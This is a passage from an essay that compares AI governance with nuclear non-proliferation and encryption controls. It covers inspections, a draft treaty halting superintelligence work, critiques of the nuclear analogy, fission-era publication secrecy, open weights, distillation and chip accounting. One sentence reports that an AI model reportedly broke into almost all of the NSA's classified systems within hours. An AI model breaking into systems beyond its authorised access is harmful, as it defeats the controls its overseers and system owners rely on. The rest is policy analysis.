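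Baker then takes the likely objections to AI inspections and looks for a nuclear counterpart to each:

- Countries and companies would fear that inspectors might steal secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same fear, yet they told each other where their missile bases were. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile under a soft cover that hid their design.
- Inspections would cost money and interrupt work. Baker's rough estimate is that, if the rules covered only very large training runs in data centres, the direct costs would be similar to those of nuclear inspections, or lower.
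- Governments would have no legal powers or habits to build on. The IAEA had few at first either. It began with research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities in a country, and started looking for secret ones in the 1990s.

Baker concludes from this that the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors overcame, as long as governments prepare. Engineers would have to develop ways to check how a chip has been used without exposing its owner's data, and governments would have to set up a modest inspection system that they could later expand.

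Baker makes a careful argument for a limited claim, showing that each difficulty was manageable in at least one nuclear treaty. But an AI treaty might face all of them at once. Much also depends on the method for checking chips, which was still at the research stage when Baker wrote. Baker also points out that states gave AI security a fairly low priority, and so might accept less intrusion than they had for nuclear weapons. Still, the nuclear record shows that rival powers can agree to let foreign inspectors near their most sensitive technology.

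### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, with nuclear and other precedents for its articles. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people could keep using existing models.

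The draft begins with hardware because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are easier to detect than ideas. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspection of all but small groups of chips. These limits might be enough if training methods did not improve.

But Scher and colleagues expect required compute to fall by a factor of three each year, close to the halving every eight months that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² just over four years from now. The draft requires no approval or monitoring below 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips until ordinary home computers became a concern. Required compute can also drop suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models,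 alone cut it by a factor of about seven.

They therefore add narrow limits on research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. They call such limits "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the chip limits last.

Nuclear material has no equivalent problem on this scale. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and the US Energy Department has since said that four kilograms can be enough. Decades of better design have not reduced the amount needed to a few grams. Inspectors can look for quantities that stay roughly constant because of physics, which is a large part of why material control could keep working as knowledge about bombs spread. The nuclear case therefore supports the treaty's chip limits only as long as the research limits hold.

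Those research limits resemble the secrecy half of the nuclear precedent, which has the poorer record. Scher and colleagues cite the restricted data rules as a model for the limits. The limits have one advantage over the Manhattan Project, which kept making discoveries that spies could steal. If researchers stopped doing the work, there would be fewer discoveries to steal. The treaty's inspectors would instead have to detect secret work, and Scher and colleagues accept that a handful of researchers with common hardware might escape notice.

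Scher and colleagues also set a standard that the NPT did not meet. They regard a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, as comparable to a full-scale nuclear war, so even one failure would be too many. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. The world has so far survived those failures. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the coalition go beyond sanctions and disrupt a project that threatened to succeed. They say precedents show that such measures are possible, but not that they will work.

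Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may only delay access to a capability, giving society time to prepare. The nuclear record supports this more modest goal much better than it supports a permanent ban with no exceptions, since controls on nuclear material did delay several countries.

### Fear and state ownership

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, call nuclear governance a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and note that AI has caused no mass deaths. Even after those bombings, governments were slow to agree. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body, but the Soviet Union refused. Hatz reports one explanation, that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. On this account, the NPT became possible only when each superpower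 could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small.

Later improvements also followed frightening events. For example, inspectors gained new powers after the Iraqi discovery. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the regime developed through crises over several decades, and they hope governments will act earlier on AI. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

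Miotti thinks alarm is growing. He quotes the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The US government responded with voluntary reviews of new models and the June 2026 export controls, which Miotti considers far too little. A model that frightens officials may also make them more eager to have it, as the American bomb made Soviet leaders more eager to have their own.

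State ownership made the nuclear regime easier to run. The United States and the other early nuclear powers ran their own weapons programmes, so when they signed a treaty they were mostly making promises about their own organisations. A treaty on AI would mostly bind firms. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two.

Privately owned facilities can still be inspected. Companies run many of the civil nuclear plants that the IAEA visits. Baker describes how countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased that fear by voluntarily accepting inspections at their own commercial plants.

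## The view that neither precedent is a guide

Some critics reject both comparisons because they see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and think nuclear weapons and encryption software were too narrow to teach governments much about it. These critics mainly attack the nuclear comparison, since it has inspired more proposals. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) was an early example of this criticism.

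### Three arguments against the non-proliferation model

Two years later, Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University set out the case in detail in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its breadth of use, how easily governments can withhold it, and how its value grows.

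Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly because of nuclear weapons. AI has uses in almost every industry, and Horowitz and Kahn expect most of them to be commercial or, if military, to involve tasks such as decision support rather than weapons. They accept that a model might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but argue that a doctorate in physics might too, and that governments do not regulate doctorates like weapons.

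AI's breadth is a good reason not to put the whole field under one restrictive regime, but it is a weaker objection to proposals that cover only part of the field, such as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which would let people keep using existing models. The comparison with doctorates is also shaky. A doctorate takes years to earn, while a downloaded model could help any number of people at once, so much depends on how much help it gives.

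Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, whose members supply nuclear material for peaceful uses and refuse it to countries that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. In their view, enriched uranium and plutonium meet this condition, and nothing in AI does. Chips come closest, but Horowitz and Kahn expect other countries to catch up in making them and better algorithms to reduce the need for them. If open-weight models are good enough for most business and military work, countries will also have less reason to stockpile the chips that a cartel could withhold.

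Kemp's findings on centrifuges suggest that nuclear material was harder to withhold than this argument implies. A 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika summarised in Russian, also warns that the analogy assumes nuclear control had successes that experts still dispute.

The remaining argument is that even one old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much governments fear another country getting its first weapon. They group AI instead with engines and aircraft carriers, whose usefulness depends on how well they perform. They allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

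As alternatives, they recommend national regulators and international standards bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Telecommunication Union. These precedents also depended on particular conditions. The telecommunication union began as the International Telegraph Union, which governments founded in 1865 because the telegraph required agreements across borders, according to Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Every member gained from connecting its lines to the others, but a government that wants a dangerous capability for itself has no such reason to follow a common standard.

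### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call such technologies "normal" even when they transform society, because their effects arrive slowly. After inventors devise a method, companies have to build products with it and people have to change how they work. Electricity did little for measured productivity until almost forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, by which time factory owners had begun to reorganise their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades as well.

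*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The objection is fair. Slow adoption is also a poor guide to misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their case against restriction therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from a model than attackers do, and on how well society prepares.

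They consider non-proliferation unenforceable and brittle. The techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government that relies on scarcity will be unprepared when someone leaks a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one. They would rather strengthen defences that work wherever a threat comes from, such as filters for fraudulent email and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In the later essay, they estimate that restrictions can delay wide access to a capability by a few months at most. They grant that even a short delay could help defenders prepare.

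Narayanan and Kapoor accept some historical comparisons. They argue that accidents with AI should be compared to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but did not race to build unsafe reactors, because a reactor accident mostly harms the country where it happens. Chernobyl, whose fallout crossed much of Europe, is an exception. They also cite the encryption dispute as a warning, since the technology the American government tried to restrict became the basis of online banking and shopping.

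### RAND's four precedents

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with four earlier technologies and asked the same questions about each.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
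| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The "no" for military uses of genetic engineering reflects a choice of scope, since Vermeer treats biological weapons separately.

Vermeer's main finding is that governments have far more trouble controlling knowledge and software than physical things. Rules on information are often necessary but rarely enough. Governments therefore concentrated their nuclear controls on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. The engineers who write the internet's technical standards once refused an American request to change them so that the government could lawfully access communications. The government still gained some control through the physical equipment that carries internet traffic.

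Encryption had no comparable physical asset, and the attempt to control encryption did lasting damage. Some standards allowed a deliberately weak "export-grade" option, which led to security flaws that were still a problem in 2015. Vermeer adds that researchers linked the same practice to flaws found in 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organisations.

Genetic engineering is an example of voluntary restraint. In the early 1970s, biologists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms suspended some experiments because they feared that a modified microbe might cause cancer. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume under restrictions. Vermeer argues that the pause succeeded because the community was small and agreed on a technical risk.

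Later attempts had less agreement behind them. After a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies, leading researchers disagreed over whether a new moratorium would help. Vermeer doubts that a pause in AI research could work without a consensus on the dangers of AI, and notes that developers promptly ignored a pause proposed in 2023.

According to Vermeer, an agency like the IAEA might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track. He says low-risk AI could be governed like the internet, with private bodies setting most of the standards. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, he prefers the consensus-building used for genetic engineering and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

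Falling training costs complicate this scheme, because the nuclear precedent could fit a dangerous model at first and then stop fitting.

### Hatz's reply

Hatz accepts most of these differences but denies that they make the nuclear comparison useless. In the 43 works she reviewed, researchers often used nuclear history for purposes that did not require AI to be much like the bomb.

Some writers have borrowed concepts, including one group that combined theories of arms races and patent races. They found that investment in safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth uses game theory to distinguish the AI race from the Cold War. He describes the Cold War as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which rivals who keep meeting can reach a stable arrangement. He thinks the AI race is closer to Chicken,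 in which two drivers speed towards each other and crash if neither swerves.

Nuclear history also offers warnings. For example, Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the American president's power to order a nuclear launch alone with the power of a company's head to release a model that others could use to harm millions. The bomb has no counterpart to a public release, but leaving such a decision to one person is dangerous in both cases.

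Finally, the history widens the range of options that people will discuss. An international monopoly on chips is easier to propose because governments once seriously considered the Baruch Plan. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, revives a less drastic Cold War idea, in which one power takes a voluntary step to reduce tension and keeps pressing its rivals to match it. He thinks the European Union would be the most likely to try this with AI.

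Hatz treats the finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI as a lesson in itself, because a researcher explaining the failure has to work out why the policy succeeded before. Nuclear inspectors can tell when declared uranium is missing, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Difficulties of this kind have led researchers to propose tracking chips, a physical input, instead of software. The observation that AI is not uranium would not by itself have pointed them to chips.

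Hatz's review is better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of whether it improves policy. She included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so writers who had found the comparison useless were unlikely to qualify. She also treats a comparison as valuable both when it fits and when it does not, so almost no evidence could count against it. If the comparison widens the range of options, it also adds bad ones.

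### When a difference matters

Listing the differences between a precedent and machine learning proves little without showing which conclusion each difference affects. An opinion piece in Mint calls the Manhattan Project and the development of AI "polar opposites" because the government started and ran the first. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to copy how Washington directed its own laboratories, but it doesn't affect whether officials can withdraw an idea after it is published.

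A difference between the earlier case and machine learning undermines an inference only if it removes something the inference needs. Applying this rule means identifying what made a policy succeed or fail in the earlier case and checking whether that condition holds for machine learning. If it does, the inference is as strong as before, however many other differences there are. Otherwise, the precedent no longer supports the conclusion, although the conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

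One argument for an AI treaty that keeps the number of countries with powerful models small is that the NPT helped to do the same for nuclear weapons. This argument requires a clear line between having the technology and not having it, with most of the danger on one side. A country's first bomb marks such a line. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that the value of AI rises by degrees, AI has no such line. A country without this year's best model could still do much of the same work with last year's, so the number of countries at the frontier would be a poor measure of the danger. Officials could choose a line, as Scher and colleagues do with their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would have to keep moving it as methods improved.

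The same difference does not undermine the more modest claim that restrictions can keep a rival some distance behind, because even a partial delay is worth something if every improvement has value. It also does not count against people who believe that a single superintelligence would change everything at once. Scher and colleagues believe this, so their dispute with Horowitz and Kahn is mostly about what AI will become, which nuclear history cannot settle.

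AI's wider range of uses does not undermine one inference from the Baruch Plan. The study in Hatz's review that blames the plan's failure on Soviet fears of American dominance infers that rivals would likewise see an AI agreement as unfair if it locked in one country's lead. This reasoning requires that one country is ahead, a rival expects to stay behind, and the rival is free to refuse the agreement, all of which can be true however many uses a technology has. A wider range of uses even strengthens the inference, because a country that agreed to stay behind in AI would give up economic growth as well as military power. The historical evidence is weak, however, because other researchers in the review point to Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics, and a single case cannot show which cause mattered most.

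## Does it matter that machine learning is already published?

The papers that explain how language models work are public, so many people conclude that it is too late to restrict machine learning. They assume that secrecy has to begin before the important findings are published. The early history of nuclear fission is a good test of that assumption, because physicists began arguing about secrecy within weeks of the discovery, failed to agree, and tried again a year later.

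### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about the subject since 1933, when he was living in England and thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. Senior British physicists disliked the secrecy and thought the chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

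In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, but nobody knew whether it did. Szilard, who had moved to New York, suggested to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that they keep the work secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!"

Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was likely to look for the neutrons. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if neutrons appeared. But by Weart's account, Szilard wrote only that some limit on publication might be wise and that he would cable if anyone agreed on one. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French published their discovery of the neutrons in March.

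Fermi's and Szilard's groups had also found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard paid for his experiment with borrowed money, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government biography. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Within days, Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold the papers. When the French note arrived, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determined whether a chain reaction could sustain itself.

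Szilard's friends then tried to organise a wider agreement. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future results, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in.

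Joliot refused. Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes this to a letter that appeared in the *Physical Review* because it had been sent in before everyone in America had joined the scheme. Weart, who drew on interviews and private papers, gives more reasons. Joliot's team believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If they alone stayed silent, they might lose credit for their discoveries and funding for work on nuclear power. They also expected the private copies to leak.

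In April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons, and the Columbia papers also came out. That month two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

Publication continued for about another year. In April 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed. Editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them among a few specialists and relayed their decisions. The scheme was voluntary and, according to the Smyth Report, very successful. Its work soon became easier because most American physicists went into war research and had few papers to submit.

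By then anyone could read that neutrons split uranium, that each split releases two or three more neutrons, and that the rare isotope uranium-235 is the one that splits readily. Weart lists four findings that stayed unpublished:

- A reactor can sustain a chain reaction if it contains a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. Szilard, Joliot's team, Werner Heisenberg in Germany and several Soviet groups all reached this result between June 1939 and February 1940.
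- Carbon is a suitable moderator. Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson established this in the spring of 1940.
- A reactor can produce plutonium. Louis Turner of Princeton worked this out that spring and asked Szilard whether he should withhold it.
- It is possible to separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls showed this in Britain, also in the spring of 1940.

Secrecy about the general idea of a reactor achieved little, since physicists in four countries already had it. Szilard used his own paper on the subject to press the government to take an interest. The *Physical Review*'s editor forwarded the paper for publication in February 1940, according to a notice from the American Institute of Physics (1940). Albert Einstein then told the government that the paper would appear if officials had no interest in the work, and its uranium committee asked Szilard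 to postpone publication.

The finding about carbon mattered more. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs, probably with impure samples, and concluded that graphite would not work. The German project turned to heavy water, which it could get only in small amounts from a plant in Norway. Fermi's figure would have given the Germans good reason to check Bothe's, but its absence was probably not the only reason they failed to build a bomb. Some historians think that German officials knew purer graphite might work and considered it too expensive, and Germany never spent nearly as much as the United States did.

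Withholding papers also revealed that the research had become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

Breit's committee started more than a year after the discovery of fission and still kept valuable results out of print. Secrecy can therefore be useful after the basic discovery is public, if rivals have not yet made the later findings. But in 1940 the committee had to persuade only a small number of physicists and editors, and the war in Europe had given them a strong reason to cooperate.

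### Textbooks, recent methods and weights

Machine learning is much further along than fission was in 1940, when Breit proposed his committee and nobody had yet produced a chain reaction. Companies in several countries have been selling large language models for years, and thousands of people know how to train one. Their knowledge falls into three layers, which differ in how much a restriction could still achieve.

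The foundations of machine learning are in textbooks. They include the standard procedure for calculating how to adjust each of a model's weights, which became widely known in 1986, and the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published measurements of how models improve as developers add compute and data. Universities around the world teach this material, and no law could make students and engineers forget it.

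Recent methods are only partly public, including those for choosing and cleaning training data, setting practice problems for a model, and keeping thousands of chips working on the same run. Companies have become less willing to publish such methods, but when one company withholds a method, a rival often publishes something similar. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and explained little about the training. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, along with its weights and a paper describing the method.

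The remaining layer is the weights, and no open release of them can be undone. A ban on a published model could make universities and law-abiding companies delete their copies, but anyone who chose to ignore it could keep theirs. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that people have downloaded models from Alibaba's Qwen family more than a billion times. Qwen models are also the starting point for roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work. Those derivatives would remain even if Alibaba withdrew the originals.

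A restriction could therefore cover only unpublished methods and unreleased weights. It is too late to restrict everything else, which includes enough to train a capable model of an earlier generation.

For the part of machine learning that a rule could still restrict, publishing too much is a more serious mistake than keeping too much secret. A developer who publishes dangerous weights cannot take them back, while a government that has kept too much secret can release it later. In 1946 the US Army moved to release some of its wartime research, and the *Physical Review* printed papers on the discovery of plutonium that it had held for about five years. The army said that year that "much that can be disclosed at the present time" was still secret (APS News, 2024). Delay also does harm, since other scientists could not build on those papers or criticise them in the meantime.

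This is a reason to examine a model before its release. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* rejects export controls on open models as porous, but proposes that developers assess each model first and release the riskiest only to vetted researchers. Under this proposal, a model would count as riskier if it added a dangerous ability that people could not already get elsewhere.

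### How quickly others catch up

The effect of a restriction on new methods and weights would depend on how soon someone else develops an equivalent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. According to Mondaq, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July the Center judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier.

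Some of the difference may come from the tests. Epoch's estimate combines scores on many published benchmarks, which developers can prepare their models for. A single figure can also hide a larger gap in a particular skill, such as the gap between Kimi K3 and the strongest closed models in breaking into computer networks.

These lags arose while the leading American companies were already keeping their weights and many of their methods secret. Present practice therefore preserves a lead of roughly three to eight months, although part of it comes from better access to chips. Stricter secrecy might lengthen the lead somewhat, but a lead of months is of little use to anyone who wants to withhold an ability permanently.

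Distillation is one reason that followers stay close. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's owner may have spent heavily to find out which lines of reasoning lead to correct answers, but the follower gets worked examples for the price of the queries. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its own model, R1, to train six smaller models, which became much better at mathematics.

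Distillation of a rival's model is harder to prove. According to Just Security, DeepSeek used o1 for both inspiration and training. DeepSeek has denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it accepts that its web data may have contained text written by other models. OpenAI had shown customers only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly to make copying harder. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had between them used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. This is one company's accusation against its competitors, but it shows why Stout wants providers to look for suspicious patterns of use.

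A company can keep its papers and weights secret and still give a lot away by selling its product, because competitors can train their own models on its outputs. But this method, called distillation, only provides examples of what the stronger model can already do, so it is better suited to catching up than to taking the lead. The competitor also needs its own chips for training.

Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, argued in a talk published on 13 November 2026 that secrecy would become a less effective defence. HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない*, a Japanese news summary, explains that a rival with AI systems capable of research could develop a hidden technology independently. It adds that AI has already independently reached some unpublished scientific findings.

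Scientists independently rediscovered secret work before they had AI. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, thought of public-key cryptography in 1970. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks worked out essentially the method that the MIT researchers published four years later. GCHQ kept both discoveries secret until 1997, but by then academics had long since rediscovered them and businesses were using them. If AI systems make research faster, such rediscoveries should take less time.

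Achiam's argument is weaker for anything that requires large experiments. An AI system might suggest a hundred ways to improve training, but someone has to test them, and the most informative tests take many chips. No amount of reasoning can recover a particular model's weights either, so a rival would have to train its own model.

### Skills that papers do not carry

Some knowledge is hard to publish even when the people who have it want to. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skills and judgement that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. They interviewed weapon designers and compared the records of national programmes. Countries that had much of the necessary information still took years to build a first bomb. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but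 its first test came more than five years after it decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that governments could, in a limited sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons if designers stopped work and trained no successors. A later generation would have to redevelop many of the skills, even if it had the documents.

An American attempt to restart production of Fogbank, a material used in warheads, supports them. Factories had made it until about 1989. When the government wanted more in the 2000s, engineers followed the old process in a new plant but could not get the same result. They eventually discovered that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential. Modern purification removed the impurity, and the earlier workers had never known it mattered.

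The Nth Country Experiment ended with a design on paper, so it does not refute MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, which also covers the skills needed to turn a design into a reliable weapon.

Large training runs involve skills of this sort. When Meta trained a model with 175 billion weights in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. At several points the model also stopped improving or got worse, and the team had to decide whether to go back to an earlier copy or change the settings. Someone who has seen many such failures will probably decide faster and waste less computing time. In 2025 companies offered some experienced researchers tens of millions of dollars, which suggests that they knew things the employers could not learn from papers. But some of that knowledge may have been ordinary secrets that a researcher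 could easily have written down.

This barrier is probably lower in machine learning than in weapons work. Meta published the logbook of its training run, including the failures, so others could learn from some of its experience. Engineers can practise on small models and see the results within days, whereas a nuclear test is rare, costly and impossible to hide. New teams have also learned quickly. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, and by the end of 2024 it had trained a model that competed with the best American ones. It had a head start because its parent company, an investment fund, already had chips and experienced programmers, but it still progressed much faster than any new nuclear programme.

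The need for tacit knowledge probably hinders a small group attempting its first large training run more than it hinders a well-funded laboratory. It does little to protect finished weights, because someone who obtains them only needs the skill to run the model. Running a model is much easier than training it, and the open-source community provides software and instructions for running one.

### The American control on closed weights

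In January 2025 the US government tried to regulate the part of machine learning that was still out of public reach. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The bureau reasoned that a model's basic design and code are often public, or easier to reconstruct than new weights are to train. Thieves could also copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

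A summary of the rule on Mondaq gives the threshold as 10²⁶ training operations, counting any later fine-tuning. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion weights would reach that after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A developer needed a licence to send the weights of a model above the threshold to any country, and officials would normally refuse one for destinations outside a group of 18 close partners. Companies based in the partner countries could qualify for an exception. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained on chips made with American technology. It did not restrict customers who used a model over the internet.

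The exemptions followed from what was already public:

- Published weights needed no licence, whatever the size of the model.
- A closed model built on published weights was exempt if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the training total, whichever was higher.
- A closed model was exempt if it had taken less training compute than the most powerful model with published weights.

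The last exemption meant that the control would have automatically covered fewer models as developers released larger open-weight ones. This avoided the main mistake of the encryption rules, which required licences for software that foreigners could already get elsewhere. But training compute is an imperfect measure of ability, since better methods can produce an equally able model with less of it. A closed model could have become exempt because someone had published a weaker model trained with more compute.

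The exemption for published weights also let a company give a frontier model to the whole world without permission, while a company that guarded an equally capable model needed permission to store it in most foreign countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the exemption as consistent with its general practice. Just Security also cites a political reason, the backlash against a California bill that had included open models and that the governor vetoed in 2024.

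The control was never really tested. When the bureau issued the rule, it believed that no existing model met the threshold, and it gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the bureau formally abolished the category on 19 November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that it also removed the extension to foreign-trained weights. The replacement mainly concerns chips, including their use over the internet, which is the subject of the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

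The government had meanwhile shown that it could restrict a closed model without this category. It imposed the June 2026 licence requirement on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in an unpublished letter, which reportedly relied on broader export powers. According to Mondaq, a second letter two weeks later exempted certain trusted partners. Fable became available again on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. Officials could tighten and relax the terms because Anthropic still held the weights.

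## Can chips be controlled as uranium and plutonium are?

The November 2026 rule that abolished the American control on model weights also tightened the controls on chips. Chips look easier to control than weights, since nobody can send a chip over the internet. Klyman and Piliero reject most of the nuclear comparison, but they accept that nobody can make a large language model without advanced chips, just as nobody can make a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium. Inspectors have counted and guarded nuclear material for more than sixty years, and some of their methods would work on chips.

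### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could build a bomb. This amount allows for material lost in processing, so it is larger than the amount in a finished weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
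| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |

The agency also tries to detect a loss before anyone could turn the material into a weapon. It aims to do this within about a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, about three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and about a year for low-enriched uranium.

Inspectors check a nuclear plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They compare the operator's records with their own measurements and work out what is missing:

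material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The accounts rarely balance exactly, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho was designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 per cent error there would come to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan disclosed that about 206 kilograms of plutonium had gone unaccounted for over 25 years at its smaller plant at Tokai, a figure that officials later cut to 59. Nobody found evidence of theft, but the accounts alone could not exclude it. The IAEA therefore backs up its accounting with surveillance, and Scher and colleagues cite agency figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

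Chips are easier to count than uranium or plutonium because they are whole objects with serial numbers. Their computing power is usually measured in H100s, after a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia began selling in 2022. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, owners would register every chip in any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

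Confirming that no chips are missing gives inspectors less assurance than confirming that no plutonium is missing. Plutonium has to be taken out of storage before anyone can put it in a bomb, whereas someone can train a forbidden model on chips that never leave their racks.

### Who makes chips and how many exist

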